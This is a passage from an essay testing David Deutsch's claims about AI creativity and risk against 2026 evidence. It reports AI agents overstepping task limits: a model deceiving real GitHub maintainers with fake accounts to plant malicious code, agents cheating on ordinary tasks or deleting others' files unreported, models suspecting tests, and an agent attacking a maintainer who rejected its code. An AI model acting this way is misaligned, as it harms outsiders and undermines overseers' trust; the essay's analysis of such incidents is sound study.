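All this is strong evidence about problems that nobody had solved, but weak evidence about the other difficulties. People had posed the famous problems long before, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. There was also no opponent to make the problems harder as someone got closer to solving them.

### Jobs without an answer key

The blogger at Deep Dish had distinguished problems like these from most of life. He readily accepted that AlphaZero was a superhuman Go player, but it could play itself a billion times and receive points whenever it won, and he said almost nothing in real life is like that. He expected AI progress to be "spiky", with superb tools for well-defined jobs but nothing that could handle everything humans can. At the time, AI agents could match people about half the time on some hour-long tasks but still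 had trouble ordering a burrito.

A reader replied that this reflected where companies had started. The reader said they were using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on math and code because success there is easy to check, and would extend it to other things once that had worked. The blogger conceded that agents were also improving at messy tasks, but he still thought talk of reinforcement learning sounded more like "a magical invocation" than an argument that AGI was near.

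The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real, paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent at a high effort setting, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The announcement also lists scores of about 21 percent for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

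No proof checker can tell whether a client would be happy with a design or a video, so the index tests some abilities that mathematics doesn't. The increase from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months makes it hard to argue that these systems are useful only where a computer can mark the answers. But the best agent fell short of the professional on most of the projects, and people chose the work and described what they wanted. Nobody was trying to make the agent fail, so the index doesn't show how well it would do against an engineer trying to lock it out.

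### Breaking into a network that nobody was guarding

Security comes closer to what Deutsch has in mind, because an intruder has to get past defenses that other people built. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, a report on tests in a simulated company network. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

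The designers hardened this network and did not deliberately plant any way in. Both models did original security research during the test, which one would hope an uncreative system couldn't do. Progress was also quick. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network, and no model had beaten a much smaller, more weakly defended one until April.

The conditions favored the attacker, though. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, which is sensible when testing what they can do. A setup mistake also gave them more initial access than intended. Most importantly for Deutsch's argument, there were no active defenders.

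People chose the target here too, but they did not break the task into smaller problems, so the models had to find the weak points themselves. Feedback is better than in most freelance work, because an intruder can usually tell quickly whether an attempt to get in has worked. The people who hardened the network had finished their work before the attack began, so the models faced a strong defense, but one that nobody adjusted in response to what they tried.

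That makes the test better evidence against some versions of Deutsch's claim than others. It is evidence against the view that an uncreative system can't find a way through good defenses unless its makers had provided for it, but not against the view that alert people can always come up with something new.

### Was any of this creative?

These results create a dilemma for anyone with a thick conception of intelligence. If proving the Riemann hypothesis took creativity, then systems that nobody has agreed to call persons were already creative while people were still assigning them problems. If it didn't, then systems without creativity can help solve problems that the most creative people alive had failed to solve, and a machine's lack of creativity isn't very reassuring.

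Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. He compares it to Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts in 2016. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is more cautious. In *Import AI 476* (2026), he recalls thinking at the start of the year that AI had not yet shown creativity in any major way. By October he saw a "tremendous advancement" in "creative-seeming" breakthroughs in mathematics. Since Clark says only that the breakthroughs seem creative, Deutsch could still argue that they are not.

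Deutsch could also agree and conclude that the models are persons after all. This would be a smaller concession than it sounds, because he has warned about putting artificial people to forced labor, so his view already allows for a creative being that works on whatever its owners assign. But it would challenge his claims about single-mindedness and obedience, because the models would be creative beings that have been remarkably good at overcoming unforeseen difficulties while largely doing what people asked. Defenders of the competence reply could then accept his definition and worry about persons instead.

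Deutsch is more likely to deny that the work was creative, as he did with the wolf's hunting. Patel asked him about a cat that wants to open a door, so it climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. That looks a lot like guessing at a theory and testing it. Deutsch answered that the same program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could easily produce this behavior in a new place. By the same reasoning, he could say that training gives a language model a sophisticated program for proving theorems, which also works on theorems the model has never seen.

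This answer is consistent, and nothing in the 2026 results refutes it. As far as the public record shows, Deutsch never predicted that machines would fail to prove a particular theorem. But the answer makes his view much less comforting, because the hope was that people could beat an uncreative machine by coming up with a situation its program doesn't cover. If an uncreative program can cover the Riemann hypothesis, we have very little idea which situations it can't cover.

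Deutsch gave Patel an example of a typical creative act, in which people sit around a campfire and tell each other about a wolf that almost ate them. A wolf can live through a more complicated story than that, but it can't tell one, and Deutsch regards storytelling as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. Language models now tell such stories too. Much of what they write reads like a reworking of stories in their training data, but human campfire stories are not especially original either, so if Deutsch objected on those grounds, he would have to say what separates the two. Defenders of his view have better answers, which concern what is missing from the machines' work.

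### Finding a proof and posing a problem

Riemann asked the question that Alpöge and Claude answered. None of these systems has clearly asked such a question and seen that it would matter 150 years later. Deutsch's quantum gravity test also requires the machine to explain why it picked the problem.

In principle, a computer could find a proof of any provable theorem by listing every possible string of symbols and checking each one. This resembles a chess engine looking for checkmate, except that the tree of possibilities is infinite. But a proof that could have been found this way may still have taken creativity to find, since the list would also include Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

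Whether causing a catastrophe requires creativity depends on how much searching it would take. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) proposes a way to measure this by testing whether a search with a limited budget could recover each step of a machine's proof from a library of known results and the earlier steps. If the search could find every step easily, that would support the view that the machine's work was routine. The paper tries the method on Claude's proof that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where all of them would lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Claude doesn't leave a record of the branches it considered, so the researchers had to work backwards from the finished Lean version. Their scores are therefore better evidence about the proof than about how Claude came up with it.

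The two-thirds theorem is also the best evidence that a machine can do a little more than answer the question it was given. Anthropic describes it as an unintended byproduct. Someone had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found this result on the way, volunteered to write up its findings as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Claude did not invent the question, since mathematicians had long studied the proportion of zeros on the critical line, but it did recognize that it had a valuable answer to a question nobody had asked it. Doing so is still well short of posing the Riemann hypothesis.

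We know less about how well machines choose problems than about how well they solve them, partly because tests tend to leave out the choosing. TasteVal, a benchmark Clark discusses, defines "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it fixes the problem and measures only the other two skills. On eight tasks from AI development, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than a baseline from 24 human experts, at about one-thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Its reported advantage was equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A follower of Deutsch could accept these results and still point out that people had picked the problems.

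Solving a problem and posing one are different abilities, but it is less clear that a catastrophe requires the second. A machine trying to raise electricity prices doesn't need to decide which questions are interesting, because the obstacles it meets give it problems to solve. When engineers block its route to the transformers, it has to notice, work out why the route is blocked, and look for another. The models that broke into the institute's network had to find their own subproblems in much the same way, but they didn't have to judge whether breaking into networks was worth doing.

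Search may not always be enough. If the engineers did something so strange that the machine could not tell what had gone wrong, it would have to come up with a new way of describing its situation before it could search for a response. Deutsch thinks this is where understanding becomes indispensable, whereas an established mathematical problem already comes with a description.

### Proofs without understanding

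Another answer is that the machines proved theorems without explaining them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. On their account, the AI proofs have done none of this. Harrison Dupré reports that the written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

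Deutsch's definition of a person rests on the ability to create explanations, so this is the kind of gap his defenders should point to. They can also cite the 3SUM algorithm, which Claude found and two people then worked to understand and simplify. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants his profession to give more credit for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result, refereeing it and eventually finding the right proof instead of the first one. If machines can only produce results that people must then digest, understanding is arguably still a human specialty.

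But the evidence for such a neat division of labor is weak. A very long proof might contain a good explanation that nobody has found yet, and the condensed Riemann proof is already less than 0.5 percent as long as the original. Experts have also made sense of at least one major AI proof, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), one mathematician calls that proof's implications "staggering". It would be odd if the proof contained no ideas until people read it. Mathematicians also often prove things before they understand them well, which is why Tao can distinguish the first proof from the right one.

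More importantly, this answer defends the definition but weakens the prediction. Deutsch expected uncreative machines to get stuck because he thought new problems call for new explanations. If machines can solve new problems without explaining anything, then new problems don't always require new explanations from the one who solves them. An intruder can take down a company's network without being able to say why its method worked.

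The defenders can also credit people for these successes. Morrison and colleagues had developed the lasagna modules, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the method for Navier–Stokes, and Coppersmith the multiplication algorithm. Deutsch similarly traced the value of trading software to its owner's idea. People clearly made these successes possible, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams knew about ideas very close to the right one and still needed Claude to find the algorithm. A machine whose goal was to do harm could also use human ideas, including those in the large literature on how to break things.

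On some very hard problems, machines have found what people had missed, which weakens the inference from "it isn't a person" to "people can out-create it". This doesn't refute the thick view as an account of what a person is, and the view may even be right that these systems lack something important that Riemann had.

### An opponent who responds

AI systems still do poorly at some tasks that people find easy. Clark reports on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what people grasp at a glance from pictures and videos. One question shows a bookcase and asks whether more books would fit. People scored 93.1 percent overall, and the best AI system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the two models that compromised the institute's network in every completed run.

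Deutsch's strategy needs this kind of unevenness, but defenders have to find a gap in the AI's abilities that would hinder the attack. GPT-6 Astra's difficulties with bookcases would help defenders if it had to send a robot into a power station, but they wouldn't protect the station's computers. It is also hard to predict which gaps will remain next year.

Success in mathematics would carry over to causing a catastrophe only if several things were true, and we have little evidence about them. A failed proof uses little computing and alerts nobody. OpenAI's model could fail on about ten problems for every one it made progress on, and people simply published the successes. A machine that failed ten times to break into a power company would probably have been noticed. It also couldn't rehearse the whole catastrophe to check whether the plan worked.

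How much this matters depends on the shape of the plan. Take the 41.3 percent success rate from the Remote Labor Index, purely as an illustration. A machine with five independent ways to cause the same disaster, each with that chance of working, would succeed by at least one of them about 93 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.413)^5 ≈ 0.93

If instead it had one plan with five steps that all had to work, it would succeed only about 1 percent of the time:

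0.413^5 ≈ 0.012

Good security tries to make an attacker get past several barriers in a row, with no way around them. Calculating the attacker's overall chance of success usually assumes that the individual chances are independent. But people who notice the first attempt will make the next one harder, and a machine that learns from its first failure may do better on the second. A benchmark whose tasks stay the same can't measure either effect.

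It is also hard to tell how much the models relied on human help. Alpöge has said too little about the Riemann proof to make his contribution clear. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October release came with the human prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The network test is clearer evidence on this point, since the institute reports that the models had no help during the attack.

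Above all, none of these results involves people who can fight back however they choose. A chess engine's opponent responds to every move, but both players must obey the rules. The models in the network test had far more freedom, but nobody responded to them. Testing Deutsch's claim would require both responsive opponents and that freedom. The obvious experiment is to rerun the network test with skilled defenders who know that an attack is under way and may do whatever they can think of, including disconnecting machines, planting false information and rebuilding parts of the network overnight.

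Such a test should run for weeks, because Deutsch expects people to win in the end. An attacker that did its damage on the first day and was helpless by the tenth would fit both his prediction and that of anyone who fears that one day is enough to cause a catastrophe.

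## Do systems that are not persons pursue goals of their own?

People chose the target for the two models that broke into the institute's simulated network. Deutsch could admire the models' skill and still call them tools that did what their users asked. It would be more worrying if such systems also pursued goals that nobody had given them. "A goal of its own" could mean one that a machine chose for itself, as a person in Deutsch's sense does, or one that its makers and users didn't intend. An unintended goal would be enough to make the machine dangerous.

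### Role-play and the "as if" reply

The blogger at Deep Dish argues that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to language models because they aren't agents, though he doesn't dispute the argument itself. In his view, an agent needs an ongoing reward signal, but a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are frozen once training ends. He thinks an agent also needs some way of acting on the world to move it toward its goals, and a lasting state in which to pursue them, whereas a chatbot conversation starts from nothing and soon ends.

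He applied this to a much-discussed test in which Claude blackmailed engineers who had threatened to shut it down. He thought the researchers had prompted the model to play a part, and it did. They then closed that instance, and Claude went back to "happily dying a billion times a day", which he argued nothing with a survival instinct would do.

Ali Afroz, the reader who answered that only behavior matters, was right about the harm. If an actor playing a thief walks off with your wallet, you have still lost it. But his "as if" reply doesn't address what the role-play objection implies about when a model will do harm. If a model attacks people only when a script calls for it, a different script will stop it, and anyone who doesn't write such scripts has little to fear. A goal-directed system would keep pursuing its goal when circumstances changed.

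AI agents now also meet some of the blogger's requirements. They work on some tasks for so long that they run out of room for the record of what they have done. The model then usually writes a summary of its progress and continues from that, so it has a lasting state within a task. It can also act on the world through the software it operates. Its weights are frozen, but the genes of Deutsch's wolf don't change during the hunt either, because the rewarding happened beforehand, through evolution. The blogger's doubt still applies to anything that might carry over from one task to the next.

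### A test that reached strangers

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well several models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the set-up. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

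Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) recounts the worst run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended route to the flag off limits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried other methods within the rules and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to plant malicious code in a project there so that the machine would download it. The project's maintainers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change, wrote to them while pretending to be a human user, and created another account to vouch for the change. A maintainer caught the code and refused to approve it. Mythos 5 was still pressing the maintainers for approval when it used up its allowance of text and the run ended.

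The institute reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in ten of them. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It has found no evidence that anyone was harmed, and accepts that its own choices about the test partly enabled the behavior.

A skeptic can argue that the institute's choices largely explain the model's behavior. The institute had asked the model to play a hacker, removed its safeguards and given it instructions containing a mistake that, in Anthropic's own judgment, made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible". But the role didn't include deceiving strangers, and the institute, which wanted to measure hacking skill, hadn't planned the attack on the project. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen a model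 try to manipulate real people in this way.

### Did the model think it was a game?

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it took them for characters, it may have thought it was following the rules. When first disclosing the incident, the institute did not know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

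Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to answer this for the institute. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the malicious change, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then had the model continue from this edited summary in a simulation with no internet access, 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

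Once it had about four clarifications, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every replay.

Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also bad. It often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that would let the model proceed. They call this motivated reasoning. They think the likely motive was to finish the task, though they admit their evidence is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

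Anthropic's own replays, reported in Bot Mutiny, suggest that timing matters a great deal. When replayed from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. That fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum". This would explain why the institute's clarifications had so little effect, since the model was already about to submit the code when it read them.

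The simple version of the role-play objection, that the model attacked only because it took the maintainer for a character, is wrong about this case, since the model kept attacking when it could say that he was real. A skeptic could reply that the replays were simulations and that the model may have detected this, whatever it wrote in its notes. That is possible, but the original maintainers were real, and models also mistake real situations for simulated ones in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models voiced the idea of being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. If a system sometimes makes this mistake, it could do real harm while role-playing.

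### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

To find out whether Mythos 5 was an outlier, the institute's researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
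|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack to be wrong or against the rules. GPT-5.5 mostly didn't see how to carry it out, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret because it described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of its runs. It may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet, although the attacks went beyond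 its instructions even in a simulation.

Some models that hardly ever started an attack would continue one. In replays of the July incident, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were given Mythos 5's half-finished work and frequently carried on with it, even though they said when asked that this would harm a real person. Both were much more consistent when asked only whether the maintainer was real. This fits Anthropic's idea of momentum and suggests that a model's behavior depends heavily on what is already under way.

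Anthropic's later models did better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their makers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. The problem has grown since. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's own reviewers found signs of the model treating the situation as a test, and letting this affect a real choice, in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that the company says almost nothing about how much the suspicion improves or worsens the model's behavior.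 Until somebody measures that, a low rate of misconduct in a test is only weak evidence of a low rate elsewhere.

### Cheating at ordinary work

Few people will ask an AI to break into a network, so it is useful to test how agents behave on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often they cheat on such tasks as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model is tested on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with every variant repeated five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or violates a limit it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using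 and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Some of the most competent systems here cheat least, which is evidence against the idea that cheating is just what happens when one builds a competent optimizer. UK AISI came to a similar view earlier in the year. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests, but CyberScoop says that the cheating did not track how capable a model was and that the researchers blamed training techniques. One of the blogger's readers had been hopeful about the problem, reasoning that a model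 that cheats is a bad product, so companies have every incentive to fix it.

I would not rely on this too heavily. The attack rates in the institute's simulations did rise with each successive OpenAI model, but we can't assume that the two kinds of misconduct have the same cause. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) expresses the natural worry about small-scale cheating in its headline, but a model could be careless with files and scrupulous in how it treats strangers, or the reverse.

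OpenAI's models show how hard it is to compare UK AISI's tests with Gray Swan's ranking. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the best score in Gray Swan's ranking. Perhaps OpenAI fixed the fault, or perhaps the new model is better at noticing tests. Or honesty about ordinary work may not predict much about how a model behaves during a hacking challenge.

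### Wanting to finish the task, and wanting something else

In all these cases, models overstepped the limits of a task in order to complete it. The evidence for this is strong because it comes from several companies' models, from outside testers as well as developers, and from at least one episode with real victims. Finding a model that carried an aim from one task to the next, or that fought people who tried to correct it, would be far more alarming.

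There is very little evidence that these systems have lasting aims. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals" and seemed aware at the time that these were transgressions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic is "fairly confident" that similar behavior in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview came from attempts to solve users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders have also tested models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models the chance to sabotage safety research while the models worked as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. A model that cared about the freedom of future models would have had a motive to do so. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though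 two of the models often refused to help with such research.

A model with a lasting goal and some ability to deceive would probably hide that goal, so a test that finds no such goal is weaker evidence than a test that finds no cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents that summer.

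The evidence on correction is mixed. In their most extreme set of replays, Järviniemi and colleagues kept all 16 clarifications and added a section that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack. It stopped in 22 of 25 replays. At that stage, facts about who would get hurt had not stopped it at all, whereas an order usually did. That is closer to Deutsch's obedient moron than to a paperclip maximizer, which would ignore both. But three failures in 25 is a poor record for such a plain instruction, even though the order appeared in a summary and a user would normally give it directly.

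Anthropic (2026) describes a case that occurred outside any test. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent was certainly resisting a human decision, but the maintainer was an obstacle to its task, not the person in charge of the agent. The owner of such an agent can give it a combative personality, so the role-play objection may have some force here. It has more force against the simulations described in the same post, because Anthropic designed those to bring out misconduct.

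AI agents are still well short of being able to survive a determined effort to shut them down, according to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled partly from an evaluator's own tests. The list includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. The agent did not take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them.

Overstepping answers much of Müller and Cannon's question about how a program would come to act outside its game. Mythos 5 began with a task inside a simulated network and ended up writing emails to strangers. It did so because the permitted routes had failed and it had learned from human writing what GitHub is and how maintainers can be persuaded. It needed no new final goal. It could also say, when asked, that its plan would hurt someone, and then carry out the plan, much as Häggström supposed a machine might. But it also made excuses,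 and a reminder about real people cut its attacks from 83 percent to 13. A pure flag-maximizer would not have needed the excuses or responded to the reminder. Moral considerations seem to have influenced the model somewhat, and least when it was already committed.

This is roughly how the imagined trading program would have to behave. It takes a goal somebody gave it, finds the proper route blocked, and acts against people who were never part of the job. Mythos 5 also failed in the way Deutsch would expect, since a person read the code and rejected it. The blogger is right that nobody has found a language model with an ongoing project of its own, but he could not fairly describe the July attack as a model doing what its testers had prompted it to do.

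### Misuse and accidents

Even if the blogger is right that no system short of a person ever has a goal of its own, people who want to kill could still use AI to do it. One of his readers, Sonnie Bailey, worried more about this than about rogue machines. She pointed out that an AI could make it much easier to engineer a catastrophic disease without any intent or creativity of its own.

Anthropic released the generally available version of Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards because it judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Gray Swan, which tests such safeguards, found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who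 gets an answer is still a long way from having a weapon, but very large numbers of people can use these systems. Criminals already use them for hacking. According to Bot Mutiny, the security company CrowdStrike found that four previously unreported hacking groups used Claude and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in attacks between May and August 2026.

Deutsch's main reassurance is that people can outthink a machine with no new ideas, but this doesn't help here because a terrorist with a machine has as many new ideas as anyone else. Deutsch could answer that the terrorist's opponents are more numerous and have machines too. That may well be enough in computer security, where defenders can find and repair the same flaws that attackers look for. It is less convincing for a pandemic, because a virus can spread around the world before anyone has made a vaccine, however clever the people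 working on it.

Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude was told, during an outside partner's evaluations, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration mistake had put it on the open internet. The models' biased reasoning made matters worse, but the incidents began with that mistake, and a perfectly obedient program could have done damage in the same position.

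Most accidents of this kind end when somebody notices and turns the machine off, since it has no reason to resist. That is why Deutsch can compare AI safety to driverless-car safety. To become a catastrophe, an accident would have to do its harm very quickly or happen in many places at once. One car maker's faulty brakes affect only its own cars, but a fault in a model used by thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies could affect all of them on the same day.

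### Losing influence a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that might happen without any distinct event, such as an accident or an act of misuse, that people could notice and respond to. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers, whose wages pay for what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate if conditions get bad enough. Cultures survive only if people find their ideas worth repeating.

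If AI systems come to do most human work at lower cost, companies and governments will no longer need people and will be under much less pressure to look after them. Oil-rich states suggest how this might work. Their rulers can pay for an army without taxing citizens much, and they often give those citizens little say. People would still have votes, property and the right to complain, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these protections to weaken too, because losses in one area make it harder to resist in another. For example, companies that no longer depend on human labor could spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them, and AI-written media could persuade the public that the laws are fine. Humanity might eventually be unable to regain its influence, or even to secure the means to live.

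No machine in this scenario has to seek power or disobey its owner. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that kept slow human officials might fear falling behind its rivals.

People might let this happen even though they would own the machines and could see what was going on, because each step would look reasonable to whoever took it, and reversing course would require competitors to act together, which they are often bad at. But people may also protect their interests by taxing the companies or using AI systems of their own. This argument is a forecast about institutions, and no evidence for it is as direct as the record of the July incident.

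Deutsch's view gives another reason for doubt, but it applies only to people who come up with new ideas. If only persons can create new explanations, an economy will always need such people to keep growing, and they will keep some bargaining power. Most people earn a living by doing things that somebody already knows how to do, and they could lose their bargaining power even if Deutsch is right about creativity.

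If Kulveit and colleagues are right, catastrophe may not require any single machine to achieve the "sufficiently competent optimization" of the competence reply. Many modest systems might be enough, each good at its own job and none able to defeat a roomful of engineers. The phrase would still fit if the whole economy counts as an optimizer, since it steers resources toward whatever is profitable. But then the danger would be a market in which very few people still take part, and nobody could deal with that by finding one machine and switching it off.

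## Which predictions change with the definition

When Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer to approve its code, the maintainer had the same problem whether or not the model "really" wanted anything. Much of the dispute about AI risk may likewise be about what to call a machine, between people who would predict the same behavior from it. Philosophers have a simple way to find out how much of the dispute is only about words.

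### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts with a story by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Anyone who sees the difference has nothing left to argue about, because everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were.

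Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. His test is to ban the term and have the parties look for another sentence that they still disagree about and that would help settle the original dispute if they agreed on it. If they find one, the dispute wasn't only about words. If they can't, it probably was, except when the term is very basic. In a language whose only moral word was "good", people might be unable to state a moral disagreement without that word, even though they still had one.

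Chalmers also suggests splitting a contested word in two. Here, intelligence-1 could mean the power to create explanations and choose goals, and intelligence-2 could mean skill at reaching goals. Deutsch and Bostrom can then agree that a chess engine has some intelligence-2 and no intelligence-1. They still disagree about whether a machine with no intelligence-1 could have enough intelligence-2 to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, so the dispute is what Chalmers calls partly verbal. A wholly verbal dispute would have been surprising, since philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. For that reason, *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts "a heavy burden of proof" on anyone who accuses them of merely arguing about words.

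Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) recommends a stricter version, which also bans synonyms and any new word in their place. The parties have to describe what they expect to see, or how the thing works inside. Two people who disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound in an empty forest will find that one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing, so both can be right. But if they disagree about whether Socrates will die when he drinks hemlock, they will still disagree whatever words they use. Yudkowsky adds that a shared word can hide a disagreement. Futurists might all say that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, then discover that they expect quite different things once they can't use the term.

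Yudkowsky's version is mainly useful for finding disagreements about what will happen. Chalmers's version can also reveal moral disagreements, which may remain even when people expect the same events.

### An agent with $100,000

According to Fortune (2023), DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman has proposed a test in which an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by devising an original product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale.

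Suppose a company tries this. It gives an AI agent the money, a bank account, unrestricted internet access and a year to reach the target. It also sets a few rules, such as not lying to customers and not breaking into anyone's computer. The agent runs on a language model that people trained to meet objectives they had set, and both sides must keep to that description whatever the agent does later. Neither side may use the words "intelligence", "AGI", "creative" or "person", or replace them with "mind", "understand" or "tool".

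Deutsch would probably expect the agent to be very good at much of the work. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organization TNO, he said that AIs can run huge factories and that their power amazes him every year. He would also expect accidents. He compared the risks to those of the steam locomotive, which killed a member of parliament at its first public demonstration, and he called for close supervision at first because we don't know exactly what rules to give these systems. But he would expect the agent to stick to the kinds of business its training had prepared it for. If something happened that its training didn't cover, it would repeat what used to work or stop. If people set out to shut it down, they would eventually do something it couldn't respond to.

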